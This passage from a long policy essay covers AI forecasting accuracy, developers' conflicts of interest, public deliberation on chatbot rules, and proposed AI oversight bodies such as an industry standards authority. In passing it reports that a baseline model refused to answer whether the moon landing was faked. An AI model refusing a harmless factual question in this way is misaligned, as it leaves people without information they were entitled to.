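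The executives' forecasts have since held up better than the panel's. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For example, in 2025, 23% of the panel's experts and 6% of the public thought AI would master FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. AI scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one.

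Todd is a panellist and had argued before mid-2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion. Executives' remarks are also vaguer than a panellist's percentages and easier to score generously, and anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate in a year of fast progress. Even so, the people with the largest stake made some of the best forecasts of what AI could do, which weakens the case for dismissing a developer's opinion because of who pays for it.

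However, being right about AI's abilities does not make them right about its dangers. The panel's experts and superforecasters are more worried than the public about these dangers in some respects and more hopeful in others. The figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

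| Forecast, April to June 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance, by 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year in which AI manages day-long software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The median expert also gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI advanced rapidly by 2030, and a 2% chance if it advanced slowly. People who expect a technology to be more powerful can consistently expect it to do both more good and more harm. So the experts did not play down accidents, but they were more willing than the public to accept them in return for the benefits, which is partly a value judgement.

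None of these surveys asked developers whether their own next model was safe, the judgement on which they have the most to gain. A general forecast about 2050 is a poor substitute for that judgement.

### What research papers value, and who pays for them

Research papers show what a field considers worth measuring. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, analysed sentence by sentence how 100 highly cited papers justified their research. The papers came from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Nearly all emphasised performance, and most emphasised efficiency and novelty. Only 15% connected the research to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55% over the decade.

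A paper about a faster training method doesn't have to discuss its social effects, and omitting harms is not the same as denying them. Academics prize performance and novelty too, so company money cannot be the whole explanation. The study also ends before 2020, when one of the two conferences began asking for statements about broader impact. But it is good evidence that researchers habitually focus on performance and leave out harms. Because the field rewards better scores, it will have many ways to show that a model has improved but few ways to show that it should not exist.

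Medicine has much better evidence on how funding affects results. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results than those with other funding, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies were at least as well conducted by the usual measures of quality. Sponsors can get the answers they want without faking anything, for instance by comparing a new drug with a weak rival or by not publishing a disappointing trial.

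Tobacco is the extreme case. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of reviewers with ties to tobacco companies concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of other reviewers.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, so it would be unfair to assume that AI research is as compromised as tobacco research was. A fair test would compare company-funded and independent evaluations of the same models, as Lundh's team did for drugs. But many independent evaluators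 depend on developers for access to a model before its release, so developers can prevent some of the evaluations this comparison needs.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the company's reasons. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One recent model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

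*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November) describes an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the recent gains.

Whether AI is now speeding up its own development is one of the most important technical questions in the field. Within two months, one company gave an answer that a legislator could reasonably read as no, then another that could reasonably be read as yes. The two accounts may be compatible. The company released several models between them, and AI could speed up the release of models without yet changing a long-run index. The words "major" and "significant" are also vague.

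A company's commercial interests don't predict whether it will prefer to say that AI is building better AI. Investors would probably like to hear it, but legislators might not. Kornbluh notes that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily decide between the accounts, because the index belongs to Google DeepMind.

The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed came from METR rather than from Anthropic itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A year's progress at the historical rate would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four at the high end. An independent estimate lets other people see how large the uncertainty is, though it does not remove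 it.

### Influence over the rules

A biased judgement does more damage when it becomes part of the law. Regulatory capture usually doesn't require bribery. Agency staff who learn the subject from the industry and hope to work there later can come to see most questions as the industry does.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence on policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some aims over others. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers towards certain problems and solutions before anyone drafts a law. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the capture of academics, for example through funding, and nine mentioned companies' control over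 the information officials receive.

The number of experts who named a method does not show how well it works. Seventeen interviews can show how companies might influence a law, but not how often the public ends up with a worse one. Influence is also not always capture. California legislators removed several provisions from SB 1047 at Anthropic's request, and whether people call this good drafting or capture will depend on whether they think those provisions were premature or central to the bill.

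Control over information is the most worrying of these routes for frontier AI, because it can influence even officials who cannot be lobbied. When testing is voluntary, even an honest regulator sees mainly what the developer chose to measure and disclose.

### What a conflict of interest justifies

Developers can fairly reply that they have issued many of the warnings about AI themselves. A warning that invites regulation goes against the company's interests, so it deserves more weight than reassurance from the same source. Some critics suspect that developers talk of catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. That may explain a remark in an interview, but it doesn't explain well why a developer would ask Congress for a legal limit on the pace of AI development. However, a company that is frank about AI in general can still be lenient when it judges a model it hopes to sell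 soon.

Decisions could also stay with experts, but only those who have no stake in the companies. This would answer much of the objection to relying on developers without giving the public a larger role, and supporters of technocratic control have no better reply. But it is difficult to find enough independent experts who know the current models well, because companies employ so many of the people who do and fund many of the rest.

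The public is not a neutral judge either. A reader of the tournament report pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute confirmed that the size of the effect had surprised its staff. Estimates that change this much with the wording are a poor measure of risk. The educated members of the public who made the tournament's short-term forecasts were also far less accurate than either the experts or the superforecasters. But the public, unlike a developer, has no particular reason to err in favour of releasing a model.

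Even people without a financial stake make mistakes that outsiders catch. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is a different quantity. A reader noticed the error, the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report. The critics could find the mistake by reading the wording of the question, without accusing the institute of bias.

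A conflict of interest justifies independent checking but does not show that a judgement is wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to prove that she would have ruled badly. AI developers, by contrast, still judge their own systems in most cases.

A fairly cheap experiment could show how impartially developers judge their own systems. Before each release, the developer's safety staff and outside evaluators with the same access could separately write down their estimates of the chance of a serious incident within six months. If the developers' estimates were consistently lower than the outsiders', and incidents happened at about the rate the outsiders expected, the charge of bias would be hard to deny. If the developers were as accurate as the outsiders, critics would have to drop the charge.

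## What happened when members of the public deliberated about AI

If developers have too much money at stake to judge their own systems impartially, one remedy is to ask people with no financial stake. AI companies have paid for several public deliberations since 2023, and governments have run others. Records of these deliberations help show whether ordinary people can understand the issues and change their minds for good reasons, and whether anyone in power acts on what they say.

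### Letting the public write a model's rules

The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say over technology. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

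The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. After voting on at least 30, they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, they used software that divided the participants into two groups of people who tended to vote alike. Each statement then received a score:

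score = (share of group A who agreed) × (share of group B who agreed)

Group A contained about two thirds of the voters. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it scored 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and went into the constitution. If everyone in group A agreed but only 60% of group B did, overall support was still about 86%, but the score was 0.60, so the researchers left the statement out. They set the cut-off at 0.723, which gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

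*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, because a third of the voters could block a rule. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection.

Huang and colleagues reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits such an instruction. Developers then use those choices to train the finished model. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same.

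About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

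Across the political spectrum, the public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, probably because it declined to take sides more often. The participants seem to have wanted an impartial model more than one that agreed with them.

The experiment is good evidence that the public can write a chatbot's rules without making the chatbot worse, but weaker evidence that the chatbot followed those rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. The participants also never had to choose between conflicting rules, such as protecting free speech and preventing harm, because the researchers left those trade-offs to the model. Participants voted on one another's ideas but heard no witnesses and held no discussion, so this was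 not deliberation in the full sense.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the company began by giving $100,000 to each of ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design methods for public input. One team used a process meant to find policies that people of different parties would support. Its American participants wrote guidelines on how a chatbot should answer questions on certain topics, including vaccines, and more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents supported each guideline. But in every session a few people thought it wrong to restrict a chatbot's answers at all, and the majority outvoted them.

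In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge its models' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each person ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

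The 80% figure may overstate how much people approve of the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why the model's rankings matched people's. The participants also never saw the Model Spec and didn't discuss their answers with one another.

### Whether people understood the issues and changed their minds

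Meta has paid for much fuller deliberation, designed by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, held over one weekend in October 2023. The participants read arguments for and against 38 proposals about chatbots, discussed them in small groups by video, and questioned experts. Software managed the speaking time. A control group of 1,108 people, who had also expressed interest in taking part, answered the same surveys without deliberating.

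The participants learned a little. The table gives the percentage who answered three quiz questions correctly before and after the weekend.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does it mean when a chatbot "hallucinates"? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data do language models train on? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |
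| How do chatbots work? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |

Three quarters of the American participants still could not say what data the models learn from, even though the briefing material contained the answer. This would matter a lot if they were judging whether a safeguard works, but it matters much less for a question such as whether a chatbot should have to disclose that it is a machine.

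Chang and colleagues tested whether deliberation changed people's opinions by comparing the participants' changes with the control group's. If the participants' average support for a proposal rose by 0.7 points on the rating scale and the control group's rose by 0.1, they attributed the 0.6-point difference to the forum. They needed a control group because opinions about AI can shift from one day to the next without any deliberation, as several of OpenAI's grant teams found. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect, when chance alone would produce about seven.

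In Brazil, Spain and the United States, deliberation reduced support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them, but increased support for using those conversations if people knew about it and could delete them. This suggests that participants were responding to reasons, because if they had simply become more relaxed about AI, or more suspicious of it, their support for both proposals would have moved in the same direction.

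Some of the other changes are less convincing. The largest change in Germany concerned whether chatbots should rely mainly on information from national organisations. The German participants had started well below the control group on that proposal, so part of the change may be the two groups converging again. Chang and colleagues had also not yet analysed which arguments persuaded people.

Participants became slightly more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% among Americans and from 66% to 75% among Spaniards. This gives the deficit model some support, but the event was organised for a company that sells AI, so it was not an ideal test.

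Meta held another forum in October 2024, with 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to its *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. A year later, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on AI agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the companies. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were happy to use agents for low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. A conditional answer like this is more useful to a developer or a legislator than a poll showing that people are worried.

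These results fit the wider research. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) summarises studies finding that small, representative groups of citizens deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by the way elites frame an issue. But the companies' forums covered fairly easy questions. Far more people have an opinion about whether a machine should pretend to be human than would have one about how many failed safety tests should stop a release.

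### The Habermas Machine

Organising a weekend of deliberation for 1,500 people takes a lot of work, and Google DeepMind has tested whether AI could do some of it. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues built a system called the Habermas Machine and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that political decisions are legitimate when they come from free and reasoned discussion.

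The system helps a group of about five people to write a statement they can all accept:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings to find the drafts that the group as a whole should like best.
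4. The group's members read the leading drafts, rank them, and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, the system holds another simulated election, and the members choose between the results.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' opinions tended to be closer together after the process. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people who reflected the British population produced similar results.

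The preference for the machine was modest, at 56% to 44%, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The machine could still be useful without being better than a good mediator, because thousands of groups could use it at the same time and few countries could find that many trained mediators.

The machine would save less time than this suggests. Drafting a statement is a small part of an assembly's work, and the machine doesn't recruit participants, find witnesses or check whether what people write is true. Its users never talk to one another, so they can't question another participant who has lost a job to AI. A group of five can also agree on something false, and someone would still have to combine thousands of group statements into one decision.

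A developer has a conflict of interest if citizens use its model to decide how strictly to regulate it. A model that slightly favoured its developer could influence every group at once. Some participants in OpenAI's grant projects were nervous about AI helping to write policy. One of the teams found that people still trusted the process when experts edited the AI's drafts or participants held a final vote.

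### What governments did with the answers

Belgium's government used the country's rotating presidency of the EU's Council in the first half of 2024 to convene a panel on AI. Sixty randomly selected residents met for three weekends between February and April, heard from experts and wrote recommendations for European policy. The government presented these as a contribution to the EU's strategic agenda for the next five years.

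The recommendations were advisory and came late. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, while the panel was still meeting, so the panel could not influence the most important law on its subject. The strategic agenda that European leaders adopted that June mentions AI as one of several technologies in which Europe should build its own capacity, but they would very likely have included this without the panel. The panel was a genuine attempt at deliberation, but it is hard to identify anything it changed.

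Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, Stanford researchers asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to deliberate on Colorado's AI Act, which regulated algorithms that make decisions about people. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, a decision in which the participants had no formal role.

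Instead of organizing public deliberation, most governments invite comments, which is cheaper. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined one AI consultation in each of three countries.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Models whose weights anyone can download | National plan for adopting AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time to comment | 5 weeks in 2024 | 8 days in 2024 | 9 weeks in 2023 |
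| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Sent by individuals | 74% | 1% | 36% of those published |
| Official response | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | Final plan six days after comments closed | An interim response that linked comments to planned measures |

The American agency asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few of them. Colombia's ministry didn't attach its draft plan to the announcement, and at least one person had trouble finding it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. But the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry didn't mark any changes that resulted from the comments.

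Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. They also complain that less than 1% of each population took part, but that percentage is a poor measure of how well the participants represented the public. The 393 Americans in Meta's 2023 forum were also a tiny share of the population, but they came from a sample designed to represent it. The problem with the 326 American comments is that they came from people who chose to comment, many of whom already had a strong interest in the subject.

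The verdict also seems harsh on Australia, which held a town hall with 345 people and several smaller meetings, published what it had heard, and set up a temporary expert group after submitters asked for specialised oversight. The American agency advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being, which was what many commenters wanted, but nobody can tell whether they persuaded it. In an OECD survey cited by Aaronson and Moreno, only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

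Taiwan's assembly remains the best example of deliberation informing a law, though officials were already preparing the law when the assembly met. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists newer attempts under way in the United States: a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah, and Engaged California, a state programme for public discussion.

### What companies did with the answers

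No company bound itself in advance to follow what the public decided.

| Exercise | Participants | Known effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and their volunteers | OpenAI set up a team to collect public input |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and refused others |
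| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | 1,545 and 887 | Meta promised to report on how they influenced its decisions |
| Six companies' forum, 2025 | 503 | None named in Meta's summary |

Anthropic made its change in 2024, with the Claude 3 models. The change was one principle out of dozens, and Anthropic chose which one. In January 2026 the company replaced the list of principles with a much longer constitution that its own staff had drafted.

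OpenAI has explained its decisions more fully than the others. Its staff reviewed proposals based on the survey, also considering safety and practical limits. Two proposals it did not adopt would have allowed political messages tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, because the participants had judged individual answers without considering what might happen if millions of people asked for the same thing. But it could have gone back to the participants, explained the danger of mass manipulation and asked again. It acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with them.

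Meta's record on romantic chatbots is worse. In its 2023 forum, more than 70% of participants in every country wanted developers to train chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were authentic and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The forum had not asked specifically about children, and the staff who wrote the rules may never have seen its results. That would be a serious failing, since Meta had paid for the forum and published the results 16 months before the Reuters report.

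Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation "an important step" and lists what the participants said. It doesn't name any decision that Meta or the other five companies will make differently.

### Market research and the right to object

This record has led critics to question what the exercises are for. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, says that OpenAI's grants look like "market research masquerading as a public good", because the grants had no connection to the company's decisions about releasing models. It also criticises Collective Constitutional AI for telling participants too little. Some participants' statements, such as "AI should be more convenient", would be hard to turn into a rule.

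Claudia Chwalisz, who co-wrote the OECD's study of deliberation and now runs the organisation DemocracyNext, criticises the companies' experiments more broadly. In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she said that the companies choose the questions, treat the answers as advisory, and use methods that fall short of established standards, for example by leaving out people who know little about AI. She considers the experiments useful building blocks, but asked whether deliberation can be real oversight when the organisation it is supposed to govern has commissioned it.

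The description "market research" is only partly accurate. A company doing ordinary market research asks customers what they would buy, keeps the answers secret and doesn't present the arguments against its product. The Meta forums had outside experts check the briefing material, gave participants both sides and published the results. The criticism is mostly right about the questions, however. A product manager would want to know anyway how human a chatbot should seem and how much it should remember about its users. None of the companies asked whether it should build more powerful models at all, so even the best of these exercises offered only downstream participation.

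Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that better deliberation would not be enough. Orderly discussion encourages agreement, which can hide that some people lost the argument or were never included. A general-purpose model affects too many people for any panel to include them all, and some of its effects appear only later. Cohen and Suzor want people outside a company to be able to challenge its decisions afterwards. To do that, people need to be able to organise and to get information that doesn't come from the company, and power must be divided so that someone other than the company can respond to the challenge.

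The romantic chatbots illustrate Cohen and Suzor's point. Meta adopted its rules despite a well-run forum with a clear result. A leaked document and a journalist's questions then led it to remove the worst passages. But well-funded opponents can also use a right to challenge decisions to delay rules they dislike, as Bagley showed with US agencies. Cohen and Suzor accept that some decisions should be less open to challenge than others.

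The organisers have replies to some of this. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, said the company published its results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Publication is useful because a legislator can cite the forum's findings against Meta. OpenAI calls its survey an early experiment and says that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it is still investing in the work.

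Rose, who helped to run Meta's forums and has since left the company, concedes that many early projects were "nice to have" and easy to keep separate from the main decisions. He thinks public anger about AI has changed the companies' incentives, because it now threatens their sales. He would have the public set values and priorities and experts work out how to achieve them, much as Christiano proposed. His argument that companies need public trust is plausible, but a company can also try to win trust by holding a forum and advertising it. So far, none of the published answers has clearly required a sponsor to give up much.

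### What nobody has asked the public to decide

None of these exercises gave citizens an urgent decision about a dangerous model, and as of December 2026 no published trial appears to have done so. Participants in Meta's forums had a weekend to consider how chatbots should behave, and taking another month would have done no harm. Someone deciding whether to halt a release may have two days, incomplete test results and experts who disagree. Some of the evidence, such as the details of an unrepaired security flaw, may also be too dangerous to show to a hundred members of the public.

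The trials give mixed hints about how people would cope in an emergency. Participants handled conditions and trade-offs sensibly when somebody explained them. But many did not learn basic facts over a weekend, and an emergency would leave less time for briefing. Cambridge's review board mastered a harder subject, but it had months to do so while the disputed research was on hold.

Researchers could safely test whether members of the public can make urgent decisions about AI by using a real decision from the past, such as OpenAI's choice in September 2026 to halt the rollout of a new model. They could remove the dangerous details and give the evidence to several panels of randomly chosen citizens and to panels of independent experts, each with 48 hours to decide. If most of the citizens' panels reached the same decision and could explain it in terms of the evidence, it would be harder to argue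 that the public must stay out of urgent decisions. If their decisions depended mainly on which expert had spoken last, the case for leaving emergencies to specialists would be much stronger.

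## Institutions proposed to combine expertise with public authority

Until someone runs that experiment, it is safest to assume that experts can act within hours and citizens need weeks. Most proposed institutions for governing AI divide the work accordingly, but they differ widely in who sets the limits and who can overturn a decision.

### An industry standards body

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would give experts the most freedom, with no government overseeing it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards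 Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

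SAFA's founders based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026) had proposed an equivalent for AI in April. Google adopted the structure in its policy framework in June, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July. WLF (2026), a paper from the Washington Legal Foundation, quotes Thomas's view that the model works because of "mandatory membership, industry funding", and a government agency that can direct or veto the organisation's decisions.

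As planned, SAFA would presumably be funded by industry and have no supervising agency, and its founders have not decided who must join. The lack of a supervisor matters most. According to a Cato Institute analysis, a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over its most important decisions. A stockbroker who thinks a FINRA penalty is unfair can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Most brokers who deal with the public can't leave FINRA and stay in business, whereas a developer could leave SAFA at any time. If SAFA decided that a developer's model met its standards, someone the model had harmed would have nobody to appeal to.

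SAFA's great advantage is that it could adopt a new test within weeks. FINRA has to submit most important rule changes to the SEC, which normally has 45 days to decide and can take up to 240 if it opens formal proceedings. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds that an industry-funded body can pay market wages, which government agencies can't. It concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a supervised body would replace this with a formal process in which the government and outsiders take part. This argument is fair if the body is supervised, but without a supervisor the lobbying would move into SAFA's committees.

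Supervision does not always work either. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite years of detailed warnings about him.

SAFA would also decide which models need evaluating. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of downloadable models would probably not be in the first round. The founders could set the threshold to burden a competitor or to exempt their own next model. They have considered well-known people to run or advise the body, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Companies might be embarrassed to ignore such people, but embarrassment is a weak sanction. SAFA's worst flaw is that its members can overrule it by rewriting the standards or leaving.

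A court ruling suggests that SAFA could not easily gain stronger powers without a public agency supervising it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because private organisations may not exercise that much government power without supervision. A law that let SAFA order a model offline would probably face the same objection.

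### Delegation to an independent agency

A legislature could instead delegate the decisions to a public agency with stated goals and limits. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, examines when a democracy may legitimately give power to officials whom neither voters nor ministers can easily remove. He thinks it may do so only under certain conditions, which interest-rate policy meets better than AI governance does.

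| Tucker's condition, in brief | Interest rates | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legislature can state a clear goal | Inflation of 2% | "Safe AI" is too vague, but a maximum rate of failure on a particular test could work |
| Public preferences about the goal are fairly stable | Few people want high inflation | Most people want safety before speed, but a disaster or a foreign breakthrough could change their minds |
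| Politicians would be tempted to break their own commitments | Cheap credit wins votes before an election | Approving a risky model could please a donor or help beat a rival country |
| The agency's tools work, and outside experts can judge its use of them | Mostly true | Tests miss some dangers, and companies employ many of the experts |
| The agency does not make major choices about values or about who gains and loses | Debatable, since higher rates cost some people their jobs | False if the agency decides how much risk the public should bear |

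The best reason to insulate an AI agency from politics is the temptation that politicians face. A president who wants good economic news before an election may press for a release that the evidence doesn't support, much as he might press for an interest rate cut. The condition about values is the hardest to meet. An agency could meet it fairly well if it measured risks and enforced a limit that someone else had chosen, a division of labour similar to the one Christiano proposed.

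Tucker also wants the law to specify in advance what an agency may do in a crisis, and legislators to supervise its general performance without interfering in individual cases. Such an agency could halt a model in a day. A court could overturn the order if it exceeded the agency's powers, and the legislature could change the law. But officials would have to measure dangers with immature tests, so a clear legal goal may give a false impression of precision.

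### The president's power to dismiss regulators

In the United States, the Supreme Court has made this kind of independence much harder to arrange. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court voted six to three to uphold President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that Congress may no longer protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the president.

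An agency that ordered a company to withdraw a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power. If the agency's head halted a model that the president wanted released, the president could immediately dismiss her and appoint someone who would lift the order. Giving SAFA a federal supervisor would not solve this problem, because the president could dismiss the supervisor too.

Chief Justice John Roberts gave a democratic argument for the ruling. He reasoned that officials whom the president can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports. An official nobody can dismiss is rather like one of Plato's guardians. But voters choose a president only once every four years, on the economy, immigration and every other issue at once, so he can learn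 little from the election about whether they wanted a particular model released. A president in his second term also can't stand again.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a separate ruling that day, the Court found that Trump had not given a Federal Reserve governor a proper chance to argue her case before he dismissed her. The ruling was narrow, and it gives anyone designing an AI agency little reason to expect similar protection, since the agency would have neither the Federal Reserve's history nor its unusual structure.

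Congress still has some ways of limiting political interference. It could write the limit and the required response into the statute, so that a court could order the agency to act if a new head refused. It could also assign the measuring to a body that answers to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive duties to an official whom it can remove, so this body could not order a halt. But it could publish the test results, and a president who lifted a halt order would have to do so in public. State agencies are another option, since the Slaughter decision concerns only federal officials.

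### American proposals from 2026

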